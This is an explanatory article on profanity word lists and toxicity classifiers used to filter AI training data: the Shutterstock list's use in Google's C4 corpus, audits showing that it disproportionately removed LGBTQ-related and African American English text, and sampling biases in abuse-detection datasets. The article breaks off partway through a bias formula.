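Shutterstock's users had submitted billions of keywords for its images, so the site's autocomplete could have suggested almost anything they had entered. The engineers used the list to filter those suggestions and the site's recommendations.

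Shutterstock decided whether a word belonged on its list by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A word can be unsuitable as a search suggestion without being an insult or a sign of a harmful page. Shutterstock warned that the answer varies between cultures, languages and places, and called its own choices a best guess.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of large language models, describes the list's English entries as overwhelmingly related to sex. The rest include a handful of racial slurs and words linked to white supremacy, such as "swastika". A list like this can find a lot of pornography, but it can miss a threat or a politely worded racist argument that contains none of its words.

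Shutterstock published 28 lists in all, including lists for Esperanto and Klingon and a separate one for Canadian French. It released them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and packaged them so that programmers could install them with one command.

The company later stopped maintaining the lists, according to the compiler of a successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, which is hosted on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The successor merges many other lists and has about 13,000 English entries, a lot of them spellings people invented to get past filters. Its compiler moved 51 doubtful words to a separate file, with labels such as "medical, anatomic, biological term" and "various meanings". The compiler suggests using such lists as one more sign of a text's quality, or to help build learned filters.

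### Lexicons made for studying abuse

Researchers who study abuse built lexicons to answer different questions. Hatebase started in 2013 in partnership with the Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that helps communities threatened by mass atrocities. The Sentinel Project regarded hate speech as a possible early warning of violence.

Hatebase's *What qualifies as hate speech?* gives contributors four questions to ask about a new term: whether it refers to a specific group of people, whether someone could use it maliciously, whether independent online sources document it, and whether finding it in a random tweet could mean anything. General insults fail the first question, as would most of the sexual terms on Shutterstock's list. The last question is roughly about precision, which Shutterstock's engineers had little reason to worry about.

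Volunteers supplied Hatebase with terms, their context, the kind of group they targeted and a rating of how offensive they were. Raashi Saxena, then the project's coordinator, told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) that the rating helps because some terms are offensive only to one community or in one part of the world. Hatebase's software also looked for the terms in public conversations and had recorded about a million "sightings".

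Milenio Stadium's *Who determines what's hate?* put Hatebase's lexicon at more than 3,600 terms, and Hatebase's *The Platform* reports coverage of over 95 languages and 175 countries. That averages about 40 terms per language, so coverage of many languages must have been thin. Hatebase preferred answering hateful speech to censoring it. In reply to the objection that hate speech depends more on context than on vocabulary, Hatebase called vocabulary "low-hanging fruit" and said it hoped to broaden its focus over time. The company retired the service in 2022, and Hatebase is now a browsable archive.

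In 2018, Elisa Bassignana, Valerio Basile and Viviana Patti built HurtLex, a lexicon with 17 categories, from about a thousand Italian "words to hurt" that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had collected. They then translated it into more than 50 languages, partly by machine. The categories include ethnic slurs and words for disabilities, but also animals and plants, whose names are insults only when used for a person. HurtLex therefore covers more kinds of insult than Hatebase, but it also contains more words that are usually harmless.

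Also in 2018, Michael Wiegand and colleagues set out to identify which negative words are abusive. Crowd workers judged 1,650 English words, and the team trained a classifier on their answers to label a larger vocabulary. The resulting lexicon has about 8,500 entries, of which the classifier marked about 3,000 as abusive. The other entries are useful too, because they identify words that are negative but not abusive, a distinction that an ordinary blocklist doesn't record.

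Google's engineers would have removed quite different pages with any of these lexicons. Filtering with Hatebase would have left in most pornography. Filtering with HurtLex would have removed many pages about animals if one match were enough to remove a page.

### How Google built C4

Colin Raffel and eight colleagues at Google made C4 to train T5, a model that treats every language task, from translation to answering questions, as turning one text into another. They wanted a corpus that other people could use. Orr, who interviewed one of C4's creators in 2022, writes in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that Google's legal team therefore restricted them to public sources, which ruled out the company's own copy of the web.

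The team downloaded Common Crawl's text for April 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* lists the cleaning rules in this order:

1. Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
2. Discard pages with fewer than five sentences, and lines with fewer than three words.
3. Discard any page that contains a word from the Shutterstock list.
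4. Delete any line that contains the word "Javascript".
5. Discard any page that contains "lorem ipsum".
6. Discard any page that contains a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose.
7. Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus, keep one copy.

The team also discarded every page that a language detector did not rate at least 99% likely to be English.

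The filter discarded any page that contained a listed word, the phrase "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket even once. "Lorem ipsum" is a good sign that a page is unfinished, and a curly bracket is a good sign that it contains code. A single sexual word is weaker evidence that a page is pornographic, because novels, court reports and health advice also contain such words.

According to a copy of the dataset's build code on Hugging Face, the program went through each page line by line and first dropped any line that failed the punctuation and length tests. It checked only the remaining lines against the list, so a listed word in a menu or an unpunctuated headline did not count. A listed word matched only if it had a character other than an unaccented letter on each side. This prevented a match inside "Scunthorpe", but it also meant that the program missed a listed word at the very start of a line,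 because no character came before it.

That gap and the plurals missing from the list may help explain why the *Washington Post*, as cited by Orr, found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4 even though the word is on the list.

For C4, the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists 1.06 billion English pages before cleaning and 365 million after. Most of the loss came from cleaning rules other than the word list. Hugging Face's figures for a later copy of C4 imply that about 28 million more pages would have remained without the list.

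### Why Google used a ready-made list

The T5 team's published reason for using the list was that offensive language, like placeholder text and source code, was "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider". Those tasks were translation, summarization, question answering and several kinds of text classification. In explaining the cleaning rules, the team did not mention what a model trained on offensive text might write.

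Orr's interview gives reasons, which the T5 team did not publish, for using an existing public list. Nobody on the team was "the dataset person", and the engineers had neither the time nor the staff to curate web pages by hand. They were reluctant to decide what counted as good web content, and Google would not have let them release their own exclusion list. Using a public list left that decision, and the responsibility for it, to the people who had written the list. The creator Orr interviewed called the result "the best bad option".

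This explains why the engineers took the list, but using it did not keep their opinions out of C4, because they still chose this list over others, applied it to whole pages and set the threshold at one match. Shutterstock's engineers had made none of those choices for training data. Leaving the list unaltered also kept words that its makers had included only because they looked bad in a search box.

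The team tested whether cleaning helped by training the same model on C4 and on a version about eight times as large that had only the language filter applied.

| Test | Language filter only | All C4 rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE (sentence classification and similar tasks) | 81.46 | 83.28 |
| SuperGLUE (harder tasks of the same sort) | 68.04 | 71.36 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 78.78 | 80.88 |
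| English-to-German translation | 26.55 | 26.98 |

*Scores of the baseline T5 model after training on each version. Higher is better.*

Cleaning improved the score on every test the team reported, but the team switched off all the rules together and did not test the other rules without the word list. Removing menus, duplicates and stray code could account for the whole improvement, so the results give no evidence for or against the word list.

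### The models trained on C4

Google trained T5 in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Imagen, Google's image generator, uses T5 to process the user's description, so the list indirectly affected an image model. C4 also supplied 12.5% of the training data for LaMDA, a later Google language model, according to Orr. Bender and colleagues mention another model, with a trillion parameters, that was trained on C4.

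Orr reports that Google's lawyers did not let the team distribute the finished corpus, so the engineers released the code for rebuilding it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, ran the code and put the result online. It also published a version made with every rule except the word list, which let researchers examine the pages the list had removed.

### Other approaches by 2020

When Google extended C4 to other languages, it kept the rule that removed pages containing bad words and cited the same collection of lists. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting corpus, mC4, which covers 101 languages and draws on 71 monthly Common Crawl archives. Because many languages do not use English punctuation marks, Google replaced the rule about final punctuation with a requirement that a page have at least three lines of 200 or more characters.

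But Shutterstock had published lists for only 25 of mC4's languages. It had none for Vietnamese, which has about 133 million pages in the version of mC4 that TensorFlow catalogues, or for Greek, Ukrainian, Bengali or Swahili. Shutterstock had particularly asked for help with languages other than English, so those lists depended on who contributed. The same rule could therefore be strict in one language and have almost no effect in another.

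For GPT-3, OpenAI instead trained a classifier to pick out web pages similar to Wikipedia, a collection of books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Bender and colleagues say that this reportedly removed unintelligible pages effectively, but that nobody had measured what else it removed. A developer could therefore avoid using a word list and still not know whose writing the filter excluded.

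*The Pile* (2021), which describes an 800-gigabyte collection of academic papers, books, code and web pages, argues for documenting questionable content instead of eliminating it. It reasons that the right training data depends on what a model is for, and that people using a general-purpose corpus should make that choice themselves. The collection does exclude a few entire datasets.

"The Pile: An 800GB Dataset of Diverse Text for Language Modeling" (2020) reports the percentage of words flagged as profane in each part of its corpus. Each word of the English sentences was checked with profanity-checker, a software package whose classifier was trained on several profanity lists and a set of labelled Wikipedia comments. Most parts had a smaller share of flagged words than the part taken from Common Crawl.

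A classifier run on single words can't use context, which is its main advantage over a list. The builders restricted the test to English partly because the package always flagged "die", a German word for "the", as profane. They called the figures only a proxy for profanity, and also ran the classifier on whole sentences to give it some context. The same error in C4's filter would have deleted a page, but here it only made a chart less accurate.

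*The Pile* also compared models trained on equal amounts of raw Common Crawl and of CC-100, a corpus whose makers had discarded pages that looked too similar to or too different from Wikipedia. The model trained on raw text was better at predicting the varied contents of the Pile dataset, which the paper attributed to the diversity that CC-100 had lost. CC-100's filter was not a word list, but the result shows that filtering can make a corpus worse, depending on what it removes and how researchers test the model.

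### What a mistake costs

In 2010 Google introduced Google Instant, which showed search results while a person was still typing. *Seven Words You Can't Say On Google Instant* (theodp, 2010), posted on the technology site Slashdot, reported that users had to press Enter to see results for words Google considered dirty. Wrongly blocking a search suggestion is a small nuisance to the user. Failing to block one is worse for the company, because a customer may see something obscene that they never asked for, so the company has good reason to put doubtful words on its list.

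In a training corpus, by contrast, false matches probably do more harm than misses. One obscene page among 365 million probably makes little difference to a model, while a false match deletes everything else on the page. The swastika, for example, is also an ancient religious symbol in Hinduism and Buddhism. People can still type the word into a search box that doesn't suggest it, but C4's rule could delete a long history of a temple because one sentence used the word to describe the carving above its door.

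Google now says it may make exceptions to its autocomplete policies for artistic, educational, historical or scientific content. C4's word filter had no exceptions, even though a mistake in it removed far more text than a mistake in autocomplete.

The word list used to filter C4 didn't remove pages at random, so a larger crawl filtered with the same list would have the same gaps. Losing some good pages at random would hardly have affected T5's baseline model, because it trained on about 34 billion tokens, a small fraction of C4.

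## What the word list removed from C4

Jesse Dodge and seven colleagues audited C4 in their 2021 paper *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They identified the documents the word list had removed by comparing the Allen Institute for AI's copies of C4 made with and without the list. They then examined the topics of those documents, the groups of people mentioned in them and the kind of English their writers used.

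The audit also found that the text left in C4 was an uneven sample of English in other ways. The largest single source was Google's patent website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those are probably machine translations. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51% were on servers in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

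### Why the removed documents were long

| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the list | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

*Sizes from the audit. The bottom row and the last column follow from them. Tokens here are roughly words and punctuation marks.*

The list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. C4 removes a document if it contains any word on the list, so longer documents are more likely to be removed, whatever they are about.

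Suppose every token has the same small chance *p* of matching the list. A document of *n* tokens then contains a match with a probability of about *pn*, and the average length of the removed documents is

(average of *n*²)/(average of *n*) = *μ*(1 + *σ*²/*μ*²),

where *μ* is the average length of all the documents and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much the lengths vary. With *μ* at 501, the formula gives 1,400 when *σ* is about 670. That is an unremarkable amount of variation for web pages, most of which are short while a few run to many thousands of words. Length alone could therefore account for the whole gap. Subject matter may have contributed too, if erotic stories or forum threads tend to be long, and the totals can't separate the two causes.

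### What the removed documents were about

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents and sorted them into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. They first scored the words in each document by a method called TF-IDF, usually calculated as

*tf* × log(*N*/*df*),

where *tf* is how often the word occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents and *df* is the number that contain the word. A word gets a high score if it is frequent in one document and rare in the others. The team compressed these scores into fewer numbers and ran k-means, an algorithm that puts each document in the group whose average it is closest to, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups settle.

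Sixteen of the 50 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some were hate speech, though the audit gives no figure for how many, so the remaining 69% of documents can't all be counted as wrongly removed. Grouping by vocabulary is also too crude to judge single documents, because a leaflet on sexual health can easily end up in the same group as pornography.

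Much of the harmless material was probably removed because it contained the word "sex", which is on the list. C4's program could delete a report of a medical trial for giving the age and sex of its patients, or a court ruling for mentioning sex discrimination. The program treated a hyphen as the end of a word, so "same-sex marriage" also matched.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* also describes a side effect on T5. The model splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000, and Google derived the English part of that vocabulary from the cleaned version of C4. "Sex" is not in the vocabulary, so T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

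### Which groups of people they mentioned

To find out whether the list removed some groups more than others, the auditors searched both versions of C4 for 22 patterns covering words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between mentioning the term, *t*, and being among the removed documents, *r*:

PMI(*t*, *r*) = log [*P*(*t*, *r*)/(*P*(*t*) × *P*(*r*))] = log [*P*(*r* | *t*)/*P*(*r*)].

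*P*(*t*, *r*) is the share of all documents that both mention the term and were removed, and *P*(*r* | *t*) is the share removed among documents that mention it. PMI is zero if the list removed those documents at the average rate of 7.6%. If it had removed 30% of them, for example, the ratio of 30% to 7.6% would be about 4 and the PMI, using natural logarithms, about 1.4.

The terms with the highest PMI were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual", ahead of every racial and ethnic term. Since "heterosexual" is among them, the list disproportionately removed discussion of sexual orientation in general, not only of minorities. The removals still mostly affected LGBTQ people, because writers seldom call anyone heterosexual.

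PMI does not account for document length. Longer documents are more likely both to mention any given group and to contain a listed word, so most terms would score above zero even if they had nothing to do with the list. Length is a less plausible explanation for why sexual orientation scored so far above race.

A high PMI also doesn't show that the removals were mistakes, so the auditors read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and another 50 mentioning "gay". In the samples, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. So most of the removed documents were the kind the list was meant to catch. With samples this small, the true percentages could be anywhere from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

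These results can support arguments for or against the list. Pornographic sites use "lesbian" as a category label, and a model trained on fewer such pages might associate the word less with pornography. But several of the harmless documents the list removed were about same-sex marriage, relationships and dating, and a model would need to read about those subjects to learn how gay people ordinarily live. Whether the list improved or worsened the contexts in which "lesbian" and "gay" appear depends on how many harmless pages survived, which the audit doesn't report.

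### Which kinds of English they used

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Many but not all African Americans speak it, as do some other people. The auditors could not know who had written 395 million web documents, and thought it wrong to guess, so they used a statistical model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) to estimate each document's variety of English.

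Blodgett and colleagues trained the model on 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013. They looked up the racial and ethnic make-up of the small census area each tweet came from and averaged the results for each user. The model has four vocabularies, for Black, Hispanic, white and Asian populations, each with a probability for every word. Training starts from the assumption that users draw on the four vocabularies roughly in proportion to the population of the places they tweet from. It then repeatedly reassigns each word, taking into account the other words in the same tweet, until the vocabularies are stable. "Talmbout", a spelling of "talking about", is about 810 times as likely in the AAE vocabulary as in the other three. The model works much like a weighted lexicon, with weights learned from tweets and the census make-up of the places they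 came from.

For each C4 document, the model estimated a probability for each of the four varieties, and the auditors assigned the document to the likeliest.

| Variety | Removed by the list | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

*Results from the audit. The last figure is what remains after the other three.*

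By this measure, the list was almost seven times as likely to remove a document in AAE as one in White-aligned English. The Hispanic-aligned figure deserves less confidence, because Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what their model had learned for Hispanic and Asian populations and left both out of their own dialect analysis. The "Asian" vocabulary had partly become a catch-all for foreign languages, and the audit labels it "other".

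The AAE figure has a different weakness, because swearing affects both the model and the word list. Respelled swear words are among the model's strongest signs of AAE, and a document full of swearing probably also contains a listed word. Some of the 42% may therefore be documents that contain swearing but no AAE.

Part of the overlap is real, though. The list includes a variant of a racial slur, ending in "-a", that African Americans typically use among themselves without hostility. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found it far more often in tweets aligned with Black users than in others, although many white people use it too. They agree that a filter shouldn't penalise African Americans for using the word, but point out that exempting it doesn't settle what to do when other people use it in other contexts. A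 word list can't distinguish the two cases because it has no information about who is writing.

### Checking the result with native speakers

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect model to count AAE documents in 12 open corpora. They found 447,032 in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. This is close to the audit's 42%, but both counts used the same model on the same corpus, so any mistakes the model makes will affect both.

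Unlike the auditors, they also asked native speakers to check the model's labels. Three speakers of AAE with training in linguistics judged 1,054 texts that the model had rated at least 50% likely to be AAE, and found identifiable features of AAE in fewer than half.

| Model's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
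| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

*Judgments of native speakers, from Deas and colleagues.*

The model's labels became less accurate as its confidence rose. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms or of musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne, which contain words typical of AAE but no sentences. The model had learned word frequencies from tweets, so it couldn't distinguish these lists from prose. Other mislabelled documents were in different varieties, including Hawaiian Creole.

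The table covers only about 60,000 documents. Most of the 280,604 documents got the label with a probability below 0.5, because AAE was still the most likely of the four options. The speakers judged none of those, so nobody knows how many are in AAE.

The speakers' judgments suggest that the audit understated the harm to AAE. They found AAE more often among the texts that the list had removed than among those it had left in C4. If that holds for the whole labelled group, the list removed more than 37% of the genuine AAE and a smaller share of the search terms and other mislabelled pages. It is unclear how far above 37% the figure for genuine AAE was, because only a quarter of the texts the speakers judged came from the version without the list.

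### What happened to the grammar

Deas and colleagues also searched the AAE documents for 17 grammatical constructions, using a separate classifier called CGEdit. The word list contains no grammatical constructions, so it can affect grammar only by removing documents that contain both a construction and a listed word.

All 17 constructions were less frequent with the list applied. The zero copula, which leaves out a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most common construction without the list but far less common with it, and the ranking of the most frequent constructions changed. If the list had removed AAE documents regardless of their grammar, the ranking should have stayed about the same. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may therefore have affected some speakers, such as Southern or working-class ones, more than others, since features of AAE vary by region and class.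 They did not test this, and CGEdit was not designed for web text.

Some constructions were scarce even before filtering. Speakers of both urban and rural AAE commonly leave out the plural "-s", but this hardly appears in either version of C4, so the word list can't have caused the scarcity. The web pages in Common Crawl must already have been a poor record of how people speak.

The AAE that remained in C4 was also a poor sample of the dialect. The speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognized features of AAE were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those seemed not to have been written by a human. The others included social media posts by companies imitating AAE ("Ball out by clicking the link below") and forum posts that exaggerated it. About 12% of the AAE documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, compared with nearly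 15% without the list, so the list seems to have removed lyrics at a somewhat higher rate than other AAE text.

### Offensive text that the list caught and missed

The list did remove offensive text. Deas and colleagues asked the three speakers whether each AAE text would be appropriate for a language model to write, and whether it reinforced stereotypes about AAE or the people who speak it. Inappropriate texts and texts that reinforced stereotypes were both more common in the version of C4 made without the list.

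Even with the list, the speakers judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4 inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. Many of these texts contained respellings of listed words or swear words censored with asterisks. The filter therefore missed obscene text when the swear words were slightly disguised, and it also removed harmless text that used a listed word openly.

These two percentages are rough. Cohen's kappa for the speakers' agreement was 0.19 on appropriateness and slightly below zero on stereotyping, so they agreed about stereotyping no more than they would have by chance. The team had left both terms undefined to get personal opinions. A word list can't settle which texts stereotype AAE if three native speakers with similar training can't agree on them.

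### The case against blocklists and the best reply

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using any blocklist to build datasets from the web. They argue that hateful and lewd writing often contains no listed word, that a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it and where, and that the resulting errors most harm people who are already disadvantaged. They also predict that models trained on the filtered text will work badly for those people, in search and translation for example. The audit did not test this prediction, since it compared two bodies of text without training a model on either.

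The strongest reply is that builders have to filter somehow, and that the alternatives have similar faults. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) are as worried about biased filters as the auditors, but in *ETHICS WHITEPAPER* they still call some cleaning "vital". In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimated how much there is to clean by having GPT-4o label a million pages from each of three sources, separating toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical ones, which only discuss it. It classed 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 3.9% for FineWeb, a newer corpus, and 2.1% for C4. C4's lower figure is consistent with the word list having helped, although C4's other cleaning rules may have contributed. At that rate, C4 still holds nearly 8 million toxic pages, even after the list removed 30 million pages.

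Learned classifiers, the obvious substitute for word lists, also penalise AAE and mentions of minority groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews studies in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in AAE. Classifiers also wrongly treated words for identities as signs of toxicity because those words were so common in the abusive training examples. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 learned filters were more likely to remove AAE than White-aligned English. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in a filter that wasn't designed to detect offensive content. It used CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image, to choose training data for image models, and it discarded material relating to LGBTQ people at higher rates.

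This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dropping the word list would be enough, but a weak defence of how Google used it. The audit tested only Shutterstock's list with C4's any-match rule. Taking "sex" off the list would have spared the pages on same-sex marriage that contained no other listed word, and requiring several matches would have spared many long documents. The audit is therefore strong evidence against that combination, but weaker evidence against word lists in general. Xuhui Zhou takes this middle position in the blog post *Negative words can be harmful*. Zhou concedes that word lists are "fundamentally problematic" because toxicity depends on context, but values their convenience on trillions of tokens and urges people to replace Shutterstock's outdated list with a newer one, ToxicTrig.

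Ungless and colleagues relay a proposal to rebalance or rewrite the data instead of filtering it. AAE would need some change of that kind even without the list. By Deas and colleagues' count, removing the list raises the share of AAE documents in C4 only from 0.07% to 0.11%. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages that a learned classifier rates as educational, the share is 0.0009%. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the choice of filter, because everyday AAE of the kind found in conversation transcripts is scarce on the web. They recommend involving AAE speakers in choosing sources.

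## Toxicity classifiers and the word lists behind their training data

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Abuse is rare in ordinary conversation, so researchers have often used word lists to search for it, then trained classifiers on the comments they found. Such a classifier can repeat the list's mistakes. A classifier developed without a list can make similar mistakes if a harmless word appears mostly in abusive comments in its training data.

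### How developers make a toxicity classifier

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run as a free online service since 2017. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early Jigsaw model, a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The team set the score threshold for flagging a comment so that the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged equalled the share of toxic comments missed.

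*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of these steps went wrong for Perspective. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let raters apply the label if either was true. The service also scores each comment without the conversation around it and uses only the first 501 characters.

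Perspective's scores are easy to misread because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a much larger share than on real forums. Suppose 70% of comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic when half of all comments are toxic. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with that score is toxic would be (0.7/0.3) × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12, so only 11% of the comments with that score would be toxic. Many researchers nevertheless used 0.7 as the threshold for classifying a comment as toxic.

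### Perspective's last month

Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and the *New York Times* and other publishers used it to moderate comments. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used or tested it, and another 18 that criticised it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of the 223 papers and to filter pretraining data in 29.

Jigsaw will shut down the Perspective API after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped taking requests for access in February and is not helping users move to a replacement.

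Results that depend on Perspective were hard to reproduce even before the announcement, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of test prompts that Perspective had labelled, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. This reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective after it closes, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

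Perspective's training data will remain in use after the service ends. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

### Searching for abuse with a word list

A random sample of tweets will contain very little abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. By that estimate, a random sample of 25,000 would contain between 25 and 750 abusive tweets, and annotators would have to read all 25,000 to find them.

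Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, used Hatebase's lexicon instead. They searched Twitter for its terms, collected the full timelines of the 33,458 users who had posted them, and drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither. The researchers told the workers to consider context and warned them that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

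By majority vote, annotators labeled only 5% of the tweets hate speech, so Hatebase's precision was about 5% by this definition. They labeled another 76% offensive and 16.6% neither. Many of the clearest cases of "neither" were in the sample only because Hatebase lists words such as "bird" and "charlie", which people seldom use hatefully.

Davidson and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, mainly on weighted words and short phrases. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but on hate speech its precision was only 0.44 and its recall 0.61. The tweets it rated most likely to be hateful tended to contain several slurs. It missed a tweet with no slurs that said people who aren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to live in the United States, and it wrongly flagged a tweet praising the casting of an openly gay actor.

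These errors closely resemble a word list's. The classifier had little chance to avoid them, because the sample could not include hate speech that contained none of Hatebase's terms. Davidson and colleagues recommend finding hateful training examples without relying on particular keywords, and using a smaller, more precise lexicon if one is unavoidable.

### How the sample misleads the classifier

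Searching for posts to label can also make a neutral word look like a sign of abuse. Suppose 1% of a site's 100,000 posts are abusive, and "football" is no more common in abusive posts than in others. A researcher looking for sexist abuse runs a search for phrases about women commentators and labels the 500 posts it returns.

| Posts | Abusive | Harmless | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, with "football" | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
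| Whole site, without "football" | 900 | 89,100 | 1% |
| Search results, with "football" | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Search results, without "football" | 120 | 280 | 30% |

*Invented counts.*

On the whole site, "football" appears in 10% of abusive posts and 10% of harmless ones, so it doesn't help tell them apart. In the search results, it appears in 40% of the abusive posts (80 of 200) and 6.7% of the harmless ones (20 of 300). A classifier that weighs words separately would learn from these results that "football" multiplies the odds of abuse by six. The search missed the 9,880 other harmless posts about football, which would have corrected this.

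Testing on held-back examples won't reveal the mistake either. A rule that flags every post containing "football" has a precision of 80% in these search results but 1% on the whole site.

Wiegand and colleagues found almost exactly this in a real dataset, though they didn't test the Davidson data. Their main example was a collection of 16,165 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had published in 2016, then the most frequently used dataset for detecting abuse. Waseem and Hovy had searched for 17 words and hashtags on topics likely to attract abuse, and many of the sexist tweets they found were about women commenting on football. The words most strongly associated with abuse in this dataset included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter dataset, from Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues, whose sampling was closer to random, the top ten words were nearly all swear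 words, insults and slurs.

Wiegand and colleagues tested what a classifier had learned from the Waseem and Hovy data by running it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labeled 70% of them abusive. The team read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of the 350 "abusive" labels were wrong.

They also removed 25 harmless topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier. Its F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7 (out of 100), although those words were only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Besides relying on topic, a classifier could do well by recognising three people's writing, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a third had written 99% of the racist ones.

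Testing a classifier on datasets it wasn't trained on exposes these shortcuts. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. Classifiers trained on the Founta tweets and on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, neither of which came from a topic search, scored about 85 on each other's data. The datasets also differ in source and labelling, so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

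The same problem makes it harder to train a classifier to detect abuse that contains no abusive words, such as a sneering stereotype. The datasets with the most abuse of this kind also had the most biased sampling, so a classifier may score well on them by relying on topic words. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue in *Implicitly abusive language* that progress depends on redesigning the datasets, with separate research tasks for different kinds of implicit abuse.

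### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

According to Wiegand and colleagues, Jigsaw collected its Wikipedia comments by taking a random sample and adding comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. It did not use a word list, but early versions of the classifier still gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

Dixon and colleagues traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so well over half of those containing "gay" must have been. People on Talk pages were using the word as an insult, and a classifier trained on few other uses learned to treat it as one. The mechanism is the same as with "football", but here the imbalance came from how people wrote, so collecting comments without a word list would not have prevented it.

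To correct the imbalance, the team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, enough for the share of toxic examples for the worst-affected identity terms to match the rest of the data. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They didn't need to label the new passages, since almost nothing in a published article is toxic. They also trained a second model with 4,620 random passages added instead, to check that any improvement came from the balancing and not just from having more data.

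For testing, they put identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", which made 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They measured how unevenly the model treated the terms by

Σ |*FPR* − *FPR*ₜ|,

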